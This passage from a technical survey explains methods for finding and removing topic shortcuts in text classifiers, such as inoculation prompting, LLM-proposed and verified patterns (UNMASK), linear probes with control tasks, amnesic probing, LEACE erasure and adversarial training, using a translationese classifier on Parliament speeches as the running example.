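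Topic alone could not solve the training task, as it could in a pure two-by-two design. A classifier that uses only whether a review mentions ambiance cannot distinguish between the two or three ratings that remain possible, so its accuracy averaged over the five ratings is at most (1 + 1)/5 = 40%. Training therefore rewarded attention to sentiment with or without the added sentence. In a second experiment, Wichers and colleagues used food as the shortcut and omitted the tags, and inoculation again outperformed the alternatives.

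Inoculation prompting has two drawbacks. Researchers must know the shortcut in advance, so they cannot use the method against topic shortcuts that nobody has noticed. The inoculated model also became more likely to use the shortcut when prompted to, and its accuracy fell when the test prompt stated the ambiance rule again. Naming the intended feature does not require knowing the shortcut, but researchers must describe the signal in terms the model can interpret, which is easy for sentiment and harder for translationese.

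### From perfect ties to real corpora

When topic and the intended signal agree on every training example, a model trained on them shows which feature it learns by default. In real corpora, one feature usually predicts the label better than the other. In the Parliament paragraphs, the main topic alone predicts the label 62% of the time, so it is wrong for about 16,000 of the 42,000 paragraphs. A classifier that relied only on the main topic would misclassify all of these, so training would push it to learn something else.

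In the feature-strength experiment, however, every counterexample clearly showed the intended feature, which a short translated paragraph may not. If the topic of such a paragraph suggests the wrong label, the classifier has little else to learn from and may memorise the paragraph instead. So although weak-signal data contains many counterexamples, they are probably less useful than those in controlled tests.

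With real data, a good classifier would combine topic and style instead of choosing between them. If topic and style were independent within each class, the main topic would contribute log-odds of ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49, which would change the classification only if style alone put the probability of translation between 38% and 62%. More specific cues have more weight. The Spanish place name in the invented example from the first section had log-odds of 2.30, enough to make the classifier predict translation unless style alone puts the probability of translation below about 9%.

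A two-by-two test would exaggerate how much a classifier like this relies on topic. A model trained on data where topic and style always agree might follow topic nearly every time the two conflict, while the same model trained on the real corpus would follow topic only when the style is unclear. Controlled tests could also understate reliance on topic, because most of them use intended features that a language model recognises easily, such as sentiment. A model is more likely to follow these over topic than it is to follow translationese or traces of a first language.

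Researchers could avoid both problems by applying the bias measure for concepts to a classifier trained on the real data. The Parliament corpus already contains both German originals and translations, with and without mentions of Spain. If the classifier recognises translations more often when they mention Spain, and originals less often, the difference measures how much the mention affects its predictions. Speeches about Spain may also differ in style from other speeches, but adding or removing the mention in the same paragraph would control for that.

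## Prompting a language model to find and verify shortcuts

The experiments so far tested cues that researchers already suspected, such as place names or mentions of food. A language model can also help them look for cues that nobody has thought of. It reads texts from the data set, proposes patterns that might give away the label, and edits texts to see whether a separate classifier's predictions change.

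### Describing how two sets of texts differ

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents an early system of this kind, built from two models. GPT-3, the proposer, takes five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how the second group differs from the first. Repeating this with different samples gives 60 candidate descriptions. A difference found in so few texts can easily fail to hold for the rest, so a second model, the verifier, checks each description on 400 random pairs containing one text from each set.

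The researchers tested the system on 54 classification data sets for which people had already described one of the classes. For 41 of them (76%), at least one of the system's top five descriptions matched the human one or came close. The system's description was better than the human one for a data set that several research groups had used to test whether models can separate subjective sentences from objective ones. It described the "objective" sentences as plot summaries and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews, which is how the data set's creators had collected them.

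The system also found that spam messages in a popular collection contain more links than non-spam messages. To check whether a classifier relied on this, Zhong and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on the collection on ten of their own work messages with links. The model classified all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it classified none as spam. The sample is small, but the messages were otherwise unchanged.

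On the Parliament paragraphs, this system would probably find differences in topic first. It prompts GPT-3 partly with the texts that a trained classifier separates most confidently, and those are likely to contain obvious cues such as *Barcelona*. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the user state what kind of difference to look for, so one could ask about subject matter and grammar separately. They tested this on 300 pairs of artificial text collections that differed in two ways, only one of which was relevant to the stated goal. GPT-4's best description was correct for 27% of the pairs, compared with 15% without the goal and 8% without a verifier. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4 was more than twice as accurate as GPT-3.

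On real data, the researchers selected 21 promising discoveries and had crowdworkers check them on texts the system had not seen. The checks confirmed 13 of them. The researchers warn that a confirmed difference is still only a correlation.

### Describing where a classifier goes wrong

Another approach starts from the classifier's mistakes. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) groups held-out texts by meaning and selects the groups with unusually high error rates. GPT-3.5 describes what the texts in each selected group have in common. A second model checks whether the description fits more than 80% of the group and less than 20% of the texts outside it. If it doesn't, GPT-3.5 is given the texts that the description wrongly included or left out and tries again, up to five times.

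The descriptions can help a language model write new training texts. A small news classifier's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.4% after training on 1,000 additional texts that a language model had written from the descriptions. Most of this gain came from having more data, since texts modelled on examples from the same groups, without a description, raised accuracy to 80.7%. The descriptions also helped people recognise problem groups. In a study with 24 participants, those who read a description correctly judged whether new texts belonged to a problem group 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only examples.

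This approach suits topic shortcuts because grouping texts by meaning mostly groups them by subject. If a translation classifier mislabels German speeches about Spain, they may end up in one group with a high error rate. But the held-out data must contain enough such speeches. If nearly every text about Spain is a translation, the shortcut causes few errors and this method will miss it.

Error patterns can also be found without a language model. Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, search for combinations of words that distinguish a classifier's wrong predictions from its correct ones. Their results are exact, but a person still has to recognise that *Bilbao*, *Galicia* and *Madrid* belong to the same topic.

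### From a description to a test of the classifier

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines these steps into one procedure, from finding a correlation to testing whether a classifier uses it. The language model must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The same code can then count the pattern in the data, check whether an edit has removed it, and sort texts for retraining.

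An invented example shows each stage. The data are 5,000 paragraphs from the Parliament corpus, half of them translations, and as before, a Spanish place name occurs in 30% of translations and 3% of originals.

GPT-4o receives the texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. Each pattern must recur in the batch and not be essential to the task. One proposal might be "names a place in Spain", with code that searches for *Spanien*, *Madrid*, *Barcelona* and *Bilbao*.

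**Repairing the code.** Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code's output on the original batch and reports mistakes, and GPT-4o then corrects the code. For example, code that splits a text at spaces would miss *Barcelona* when a comma follows it.

Some patterns, such as "mentions a Spanish city", nearly duplicate another pattern. To remove duplicates, the procedure merges two patterns if their descriptions and code are similar and they apply to mostly the same texts.

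**Testing the correlation.** The labels now come in. The procedure uses 70% of the texts to look for correlations, which gives these counts:

| | Translations | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Names a place in Spain | 525 | 52 |
| Does not | 1,225 | 1,698 |

The odds ratio is (525/1,225)/(52/1,698) ≈ 14, so the odds of finding a Spanish place name are about 14 times as high in a translation. Fisher's exact test shows that if place names and labels were unrelated, the probability of a table at least this uneven would be practically zero.

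Testing many patterns will produce some false discoveries. In their main experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 172 patterns against three labels, or 516 pairs. With the usual 5% threshold, about 26 pairs could pass by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/516, and keeps all pairs up to that rank. This should limit false discoveries to about 5% of the pairs kept.

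The procedure tests the correlation again on the remaining 30% of the texts, where 225 translations and 23 originals name a Spanish place. The odds ratio is 13.5, so the correlation holds. The procedure also discards patterns that occur in almost every text with the label or that predict the label poorly, and keeps the ten best.

One screen looks at texts that contradict the cue. If the classifier relies on Spanish place names, it should often mistake originals that contain them for translations. Suppose it does so for 20 of the 75 such originals in the sample (27%), but for only 194 of the 2,425 other originals (8%). That difference is far too large to be chance. However, the screen runs on training texts, and a classifier may have memorised the right answers for the exceptions. In the published experiments on language inference and toxic comments, the screen rejected none of the ten patterns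 for either classifier.

**Editing the cue out.** Speeches about Spain may also differ in style, so GPT-4o rewrites translations to remove the place names while changing as little else as possible. The code confirms that the names are gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the text still has the same label. For each accepted edit, the procedure calculates

Δp = p(translated | edited text) − p(translated | original text)

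where p is the classifier's probability. Suppose that Δp averages −0.06 over 100 paragraphs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The paired t-test divides the average by its standard error, −0.06/(0.15/√100) = −4, which chance would rarely produce. The average fall also exceeds the required minimum of 0.03, so the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

### What the procedure found

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. GPT-4o's 625 proposals shrank to ten patterns, of which the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are five of the ten:

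| Pattern | Label it suggests | Odds ratio | Average Δp for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| *Is*, *are*, *was* or *there* in the first, *no* or *none* in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
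| *Always*, *all* or *every* in the first, *never*, *none* or *no* in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Word overlap and negation were already well-known shortcuts in these data, so finding them again suggests that the method works. The two classifiers learned from the same texts, so the differences between them show that examining the data alone is not enough to identify a classifier's shortcuts.

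The last row is less clear evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses a pattern. BERT's predictions changed more on average for this pattern than for the one in the row above, which did pass. The pattern is rare and had only 27 usable edits, and they estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The row above supports their conclusion better, because RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed over 78 edits.

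On film reviews, the procedure found strong correlations between labels and words such as *excellent* and *stupid*. The researchers had enough edits to test 13 of these patterns in two data sets, and none passed. They expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to recognise. BERT may still use these words. An edited negative review has to remain negative, so other evidence of a negative opinion in the review can keep the prediction the same.

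The test did not make this distinction on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. There, removing insults such as *idiot* had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points on average. Insults are relevant to toxicity, so people still have to decide which of the confirmed patterns are spurious.

### Using the tests to retrain the classifier

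Once a pattern has passed, its code can divide the training texts into groups. In the translation example there are four, with these sizes in the sample of 5,000:

| | Translations | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Names a place in Spain | 750 | 75 |
| Does not | 1,750 | 2,425 |

Drawing 75 texts from each group gives a balanced set in which half of the texts that name a Spanish place are translations, so the place name no longer predicts the label. In deep feature reweighting, researchers retrain only the final layer of the network on such a set, so that the network gives less weight to the cue. The method normally needs people to label the groups by hand.

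Classifiers trained on CivilComments may treat any mention of a group, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, and reported the lowest of the 16 results. Reweighting with automatically identified groups raised this worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. The published figure for reweighting with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%, so the automatic groups did at least as well.

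They also compared different ways of finding the patterns, always using the same reweighting method on BERT:

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reweighting | 59.0% |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8% |
| The same kind of words, after the statistical tests | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without the tests | 65.1% |
| Full procedure | 71.8% |

GPT-4o's proposals were only about as good as a simple word count until statistical tests filtered them. The full procedure's 3.7-point advantage over filtered words seems to come from patterns that group related words, because the single-word list consisted entirely of insults, while the procedure's patterns covered every identity except *male* and *female*, six of the eight.

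Reweighting the final layer did not help with language inference. The best result came from training the classifier alongside a simple model given only the patterns, so that the classifier gains little from learning them again. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test in which word overlap is often misleading. With a basic version of this method, patterns from the full procedure gave 63.8% and single words gave 60.5%. The language model's contribution is uncertain because the single-word result comes from one training run and the full-procedure result varied by about four points between runs.

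### Where topic strains the method

Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the biases their procedure cannot find, because no simple true-or-false test captures them. This is a little too strict, since several of their CivilComments patterns, such as lists of religious words, are topical. A word list can capture a subject with a distinctive vocabulary, as in the test "names a place in Spain". But a speech about regional funding may contain no such words, even if its subject is obvious to a reader.

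Editing is a bigger problem. As with masking, the measured effect may be too small, because removing *Barcelona* from a paragraph leaves *spanischen*, the fishing fleet and the name of a Spanish minister. Removing the whole topic would mean rewriting most of the paragraph, which would leave little of the translator's wording.

Even the small edits in these experiments change more than the cue. In one published example, the targeted cue was a contrast between words like *all* and *no* in two sentences about Nepalese temples. GPT-4o removed four overlapping patterns and also reworded the explanation at the end. The instructions encourage this by ruling out near-synonyms and allowing somewhat larger changes if necessary. Such changes are acceptable when the label depends on meaning, and a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept their label. But a classifier of translations is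 supposed to respond to the kind of wording that these edits replace.

When a language model rewrites a text, it also adds its own style. Valentini and colleagues' classifier often classified Gemini's German as translated. If GPT-4o's German has similar features, its edits could raise the probability of "translated" while removing the place name lowers it, and the two effects might cancel out. Other classifiers may also react to a language model's style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models, which score language models' answers during training, systematically favour or penalise the writing styles of particular models.

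Checking the label is also harder. Qwen3-32B can reread two sentences and decide whether one contradicts the other, but it cannot look up whether a German paragraph began as a Spanish speech, so it would have to guess from the text. It might even reject good edits because it classifies the paragraph as untranslated without *Barcelona*. Editing the place name can't change the label anyway, so the check only needs to confirm that the surrounding wording stays the same. A program can do this by comparing the two versions.

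For place names, a fixed replacement list would avoid most of these problems. The language model would only suggest which names to test, and a program could then swap *Barcelona* for *Stuttgart* without changing any other word. Swapping one Spanish city for another would show how much the prediction changes just because the text has changed. For broader topics that require rewriting, a second rewrite that keeps the topic could serve as the control. The difference between the two changes in probability would then reflect the topic more than the language model's style.

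Researchers could also add the cue to originals, for example by inserting a Spanish place name into a German original. This leaves more of the author's wording intact than removing a topic does. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar edit for reward models. A language model first suggests what might bias the scores, such as impressive-sounding vocabulary. GPT-4o then adds that feature to the worse of two answers without improving its content, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs.

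### Shortcuts that the language model never proposes

Later stages cannot recover a pattern that the language model did not suggest. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, its proposals included nine of GPT-4o's ten final patterns, but its final list omitted two that combine words from both sentences. They also searched for cues in collections of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one collection, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. The researchers acknowledge that either there were no surface cues or their code could not express them.

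Rare cues are especially easy to miss. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They asked a language model to list unexpected correlations. The order of the texts affected whether it found the planted ones, even with the randomness of its answers set to the minimum.

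Jiang and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's internal activations into tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. They recovered the planted combinations by looking for pairs of features that often occur in the same text but have unrelated descriptions. In online comments, they found that features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion.

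This method could detect a topic without a word list, since a feature for Spain might respond to a text that never names the country. But it does not test whether a classifier uses the correlation, and people still have to look through many pairs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one feature separated human texts from ChatGPT's fairly well because it responded to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that collection more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. An ordinary linear classifier revealed the same flaw in the data, so a simpler tool may be enough.

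## Finding topic in a model's representation and removing it

Researchers can look for a paragraph's topic in the numbers a classifier computes from it, rather than rewriting the paragraph to remove the topic. They can then remove the traces of topic from those numbers and see whether the classifier's predictions change.

### Reading topic with a linear probe

To probe a translation classifier for topic, researchers run it on paragraphs whose topics they know. For each paragraph, they record the numbers that one layer produces, 768 of them for BERT. They then train a separate linear classifier, the probe, to predict the topic from these numbers, without changing the translation classifier. For each topic k, the probe computes a score

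sₖ = aₖ · h + bₖ

where h is the list of numbers and aₖ and bₖ are learned weights. It predicts the topic with the highest score. The researchers test it on new paragraphs and compare its accuracy with that of always choosing the largest topic.

A probe can beat this baseline even if the classifier encodes nothing but its own label, because the label itself is informative about topic. In the invented corpus where 30% of translations and 3% of originals name a Spanish place, 91% of the paragraphs that name one are translations, compared with 42% of the others. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a formula for how well the label alone can rank texts by such an attribute:

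½ + (0.91 − 0.42)/2 ≈ 0.75

If we pick one paragraph with a Spanish place name and one without, a probe that recovered only the translation label would rank them correctly about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. A higher score would show that the representation contains information about topic beyond the label. Researchers can also test the probe on translations and originals separately, because the label is the same within each group and can't improve the ranking.

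### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

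| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes predict the real tags equally well, but the large network predicts meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, which is a reason to prefer simple probes. Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

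*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best solution to one is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor stand-in for a language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74.5% of the random tags right. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the researchers' other tests suggested otherwise. They question the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe.

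Topic belongs to a whole text, so random tags for single words are not a suitable control for a topic probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt this kind of control. Its probes took as input a model's internal states at successive points in a chain of reasoning, and they could have scored well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels.

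To test whether a topic probe detects only whether a text is translated, one could shuffle the topic labels among the translations and, separately, among the originals. Such a probe would do as well on the shuffled topics as on the real ones. To test whether a probe recognises individual speeches, one could give each speech a random topic that all its paragraphs share.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

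Even if the probe passes these checks and the classifier does encode topic, its decisions may not depend on topic. If the final layer computes a score w · h from the representation h, and a change of topic shifts h by a vector t, then the score changes by w · t. This is zero when t is perpendicular to w, even if a probe can easily detect the shift.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the representation and measuring what happens to the model's predictions. They used a method called iterative null-space projection. It trains a linear probe with weights a, then removes the part of the representation that this probe reads:

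h′ = h − (a · h / |a|²) a

Now a · h′ = 0, so that probe can no longer predict the property from h′. Another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so the method keeps training probes and removing their directions until a new probe does no better than choosing the most common class. The altered representation then goes through the rest of the model.

Any damage to a representation can lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They tested how well BERT predicted words that were visible in its input, which it normally did with 94% accuracy. These are four of the six properties they removed:

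| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across all six properties, probe accuracy was practically unrelated to the damage that removal caused. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the layer where they were removed. Similarly, a topic probe could succeed on a translation classifier that no longer uses topic at the layer being probed.

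As another check, they gave the removed property back to the model as an explicit input and retrained the layers after it. Word prediction accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have deleted other information too.

### Erasing a concept in one step

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) avoids the repeated projections. It proves that no linear classifier can detect a concept if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. For topic, paragraphs about Spain must have the same average representation as all the others. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so if the averages match, it can do no better than give every text the same score.

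Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all representations. W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, P selects the directions in which they correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the method removes one direction. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 directions, while iterative null-space projection removed 360.

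Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments with both methods. These are BERT's word-prediction scores, again starting from 94%:

| Property | Iterative projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
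| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, iterative projection did less damage than removing random directions, so it gives no evidence that BERT uses those properties. But BERT could hardly have performed well under the random control, which removed at least 765 of the representation's 768 dimensions. With LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions. LEACE also gives a much lower estimate of how much BERT depends on grammatical relations, a loss of 7 points compared with 85 for iterative projection.

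Erasure can be very effective when researchers know the unwanted property of every text. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove a document's source or language from its embedding, so that documents on the same subject would end up close together. In one multilingual search task, the right document ranked first in 83% of searches, up from 18% before erasure. A translation classifier needs the reverse, with topic removed and traces of the source language kept. Fan and colleagues warn that erasure can also alter wanted content correlated with the erased property.

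The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the concept after erasure. This limitation doesn't matter if researchers erase topic just before a linear output layer. If they erase it in the middle of a network, the later layers are nonlinear and might still recover it.

### When erasure removes the intended signal

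Erasing topic can damage a classifier that never used it. Suppose a classifier that tells translations from originals stores two numbers for each paragraph. The topic number is 1 for paragraphs about Spain and −1 for all others, and the style number is 1 for translations and −1 for originals. Half of the paragraphs are translations. Spain is the topic of 80% of the translations and 20% of the originals. The classifier uses only the style number and is always right.

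Because most paragraphs about Spain are translations, their average style number is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. LEACE has to remove this difference in style along with the difference in topic, which leaves only

style − 0.6 × topic

| | About Spain | Not about Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 0.4 (40% of all paragraphs) | 1.6 (10%) |
| Originals | −1.6 (10%) | −0.4 (40%) |

The average is now zero both for paragraphs about Spain and for the others, as LEACE requires. But in the 80% of paragraphs whose topic fits their label, translations and originals are only 0.8 apart instead of 2. Real representations vary from paragraph to paragraph, so a smaller gap would cause errors. A researcher using amnesic probing would then wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using topic.

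The value also still depends on topic. Among translations, it is 0.4 for paragraphs about Spain and 1.6 for the others. A classifier that uses this value will be less likely to label a paragraph as a translation if it is about Spain.

He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If topic and label are correlated, erasure across the whole data set must either destroy all linear evidence of the label or leave topic detectable among texts with the same label. Their alternative equalises the topics' average representations within each label. In the example, this removes the topic number and leaves the style number unchanged. One can still guess the topic from the label, but the representation adds no further information about it. Fitting this version requires texts marked with both topic and label. In tests on chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. They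 did not test it on text.

Methods that rely on trained probes have a similar problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe for a concept may use features of the main task even if the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. (This is not the Kumar who led the Reddit study.) The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If main-task features also predict the concept for those examples, using them widens the margin. Projecting out the features the probe uses then damages performance on the main task.

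One test of concept removal used classifiers that could not have learned to use the unwanted concept, because they were trained only on texts in which it never varied. Removing the concept should therefore have made no difference. But in a language inference task where the concept was the presence of negation words, iterative projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever concept and label were correlated. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

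Stopping the projection early, as soon as accuracy began to fall, did not solve the problem. In an artificial data set where the concept was sentence length, changing the length still shifted the classifier's probabilities by about 25 points, a larger shift than before the removal.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma recommend checking any removal method on a classifier that is known not to use the concept. For the Parliament data, one could train a classifier only on paragraphs that do not mention Spain, then erase mentions of Spain from its representation of the full test set. If this lowered its accuracy, a similar drop in the ordinary classifier's accuracy would not show that the ordinary classifier relied on such mentions.

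Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to protect the intended signal by removing the representation's covariance with the concept while keeping its covariance with the task label. They tested the method on biographies, removing gender while predicting whether someone was a professor, and on toxic comments in three languages. It did better than LEACE when label and concept were strongly correlated. But they prove that the two methods give identical predictions if a new linear classifier is then trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Their method therefore improves on LEACE only if the output layer stays fixed or is trained with such a penalty.

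### Switching off individual features

A single direction can mix topic with style, as in the example. The features of a sparse autoencoder might separate them. If one feature responds to Spain and another to the written past tense, researchers could switch off only the Spain feature.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a standard test of this idea. Researchers train a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which profession is correlated with gender. They then set to zero the autoencoder features that contribute most to a probe for gender, and test the classifier on data without the correlation. A high score means the autoencoder has isolated gender well enough that removing it doesn't make the classifier worse at predicting professions. In *Aligned Training* (2026), a new way of training autoencoders consistently improved this score for Pythia 160M, a small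 language model.

Gender is easier to define than topic, and choosing the features still requires labels for the unwanted property. A person can also inspect a classifier's features without such labels. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for this. For each feature, the tool shows the passages that activate it, how the classifier's probabilities change with the feature's strength, and the classifier's errors on those passages. One feature of a news classifier responds to sports statistics. These are legitimate evidence for that classifier because its task is to recognise topics, but a similar feature in a translation classifier would be suspicious.

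### Putting the probe inside training

Adversarial removal uses a probe while the classifier is still learning. In Kumar and colleagues' version for native language identification, an encoder h turns a post x into a representation. One small network, c, predicts the native language y from it, and another, the adversary adv, predicts the topic distribution t. The adversary learns by minimising

L_topic = average of CE(adv(h(x)), t)

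CE is cross-entropy, a measure of error that is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the target. The encoder and the language classifier minimise a different loss:

L_main = average of [CE(c(h(x)), y) + CE(adv(h(x)), U)]

U gives every topic the same probability, so minimising L_main favours representations that identify the native language but lead the adversary to assign all topics equal probability. With ten topics, the second term is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if the adversary gives each topic 10%, and 4.15 if it gives one topic 91% and each of the others 1%.

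Kumar and colleagues did not know the topics in advance, so they built the distribution from the log-odds scores they had used to find words for masking. It has one topic per native language, and its probabilities are

p(k | x) ∝ ∏ᵢ p(wᵢ | k), where p(w | k) ∝ σ(score of w for language k)

The product covers all the words in the post, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose *sauna* scores 3 for Finnish and −1 for Greek. Then σ gives about 0.95 and 0.27, so each mention multiplies the probability of the Finnish topic relative to the Greek one by about 3.5, ignoring small differences in normalisation.

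These topic distributions draw on every word, including words unrelated to subject matter, such as *also* on the German list and *imho* on the Polish one. Each distribution is in effect a guess at the author's native language from vocabulary alone, so a representation that identifies the language will always reveal something about the distribution. The two terms of L_main therefore conflict to some extent.

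Training alternates between the two losses:

1. Train the encoder and the language classifier without an adversary until they stop improving. By then, the representation contains a lot of topic.
2. Keep the encoder fixed and train a new adversary to predict the topics.
3. Keep all adversaries fixed and train the encoder and classifier on L_main. At each step, choose one of the existing adversaries at random.
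4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds chosen on validation data.

Removing topic information with only one adversary did not work. After each round of forgetting, the adversary gave all topics equal probability, as intended. But when Kumar and colleagues trained it again, it could soon predict the topics accurately. The encoder still held the topic information, in a new form that the old adversary could not detect. Keeping all the earlier adversaries makes this harder, because a new form has to hide the topic from every one of them.

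### What adversarial removal achieved

Kumar and colleagues compared their method with gradient reversal, a common alternative that trains all the components at once and reverses the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder. They also tried their own training schedule with 50 LDA topics. The table also includes the plain network, which had no adversary. Its Reddit scores come from a different part of their paper than those of the adversarial methods.

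| Method | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Several adversaries, log-odds topics | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| Several adversaries, LDA topics | 59.1% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| Gradient reversal, log-odds topics | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |

On the essays, the method improved accuracy on new questions by two points, with almost no loss on familiar ones. On Reddit, it did better than the other removal methods but worse than the plain network, even on unrelated forums. The Reddit results therefore do not support the claim that removing topic helps the classifier generalise.

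The method may have removed topic despite the lower accuracy, because a network that ignores mentions of the author's country loses evidence that is useful in unrelated forums too. Masking the 20 most typical words per language in posts from the Europe forums lowered the adversarial network's accuracy by 10 points, to 38.7%, and the plain network's by 20 points, to 32.8%. On masked posts from other forums, the adversarial network was only slightly more accurate, at 21.6% against 21.0%.

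The adversarial network still used topic to some extent. It gave the most attention to function words such as *the*, *in* and *to*, but a ranking of words by gradient included *greece*, *romania*, *france* and *finland*.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma found similar limits in other tasks. They measured a classifier's reliance on an unwanted concept using the texts where the usual correlation is reversed, which would here be originals about Spain and translations about anything else. Their spuriousness score is

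ψ = |1 − (accuracy on these texts) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on these texts)|

If a classifier gets 60% of these examples right and one that never learned the concept gets 80%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score for language inference but left it well above zero, and made no significant difference on the two sets of tweets. It even caused some classifiers to start using a concept they had not used before.

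An adversary's poor accuracy is also weak evidence that the concept has been removed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that the adversary can be equally inaccurate on two encoders when only one of them has removed the concept. They also prove that training can favor the encoder that retains the concept, because it separates the main classes by a wider margin.

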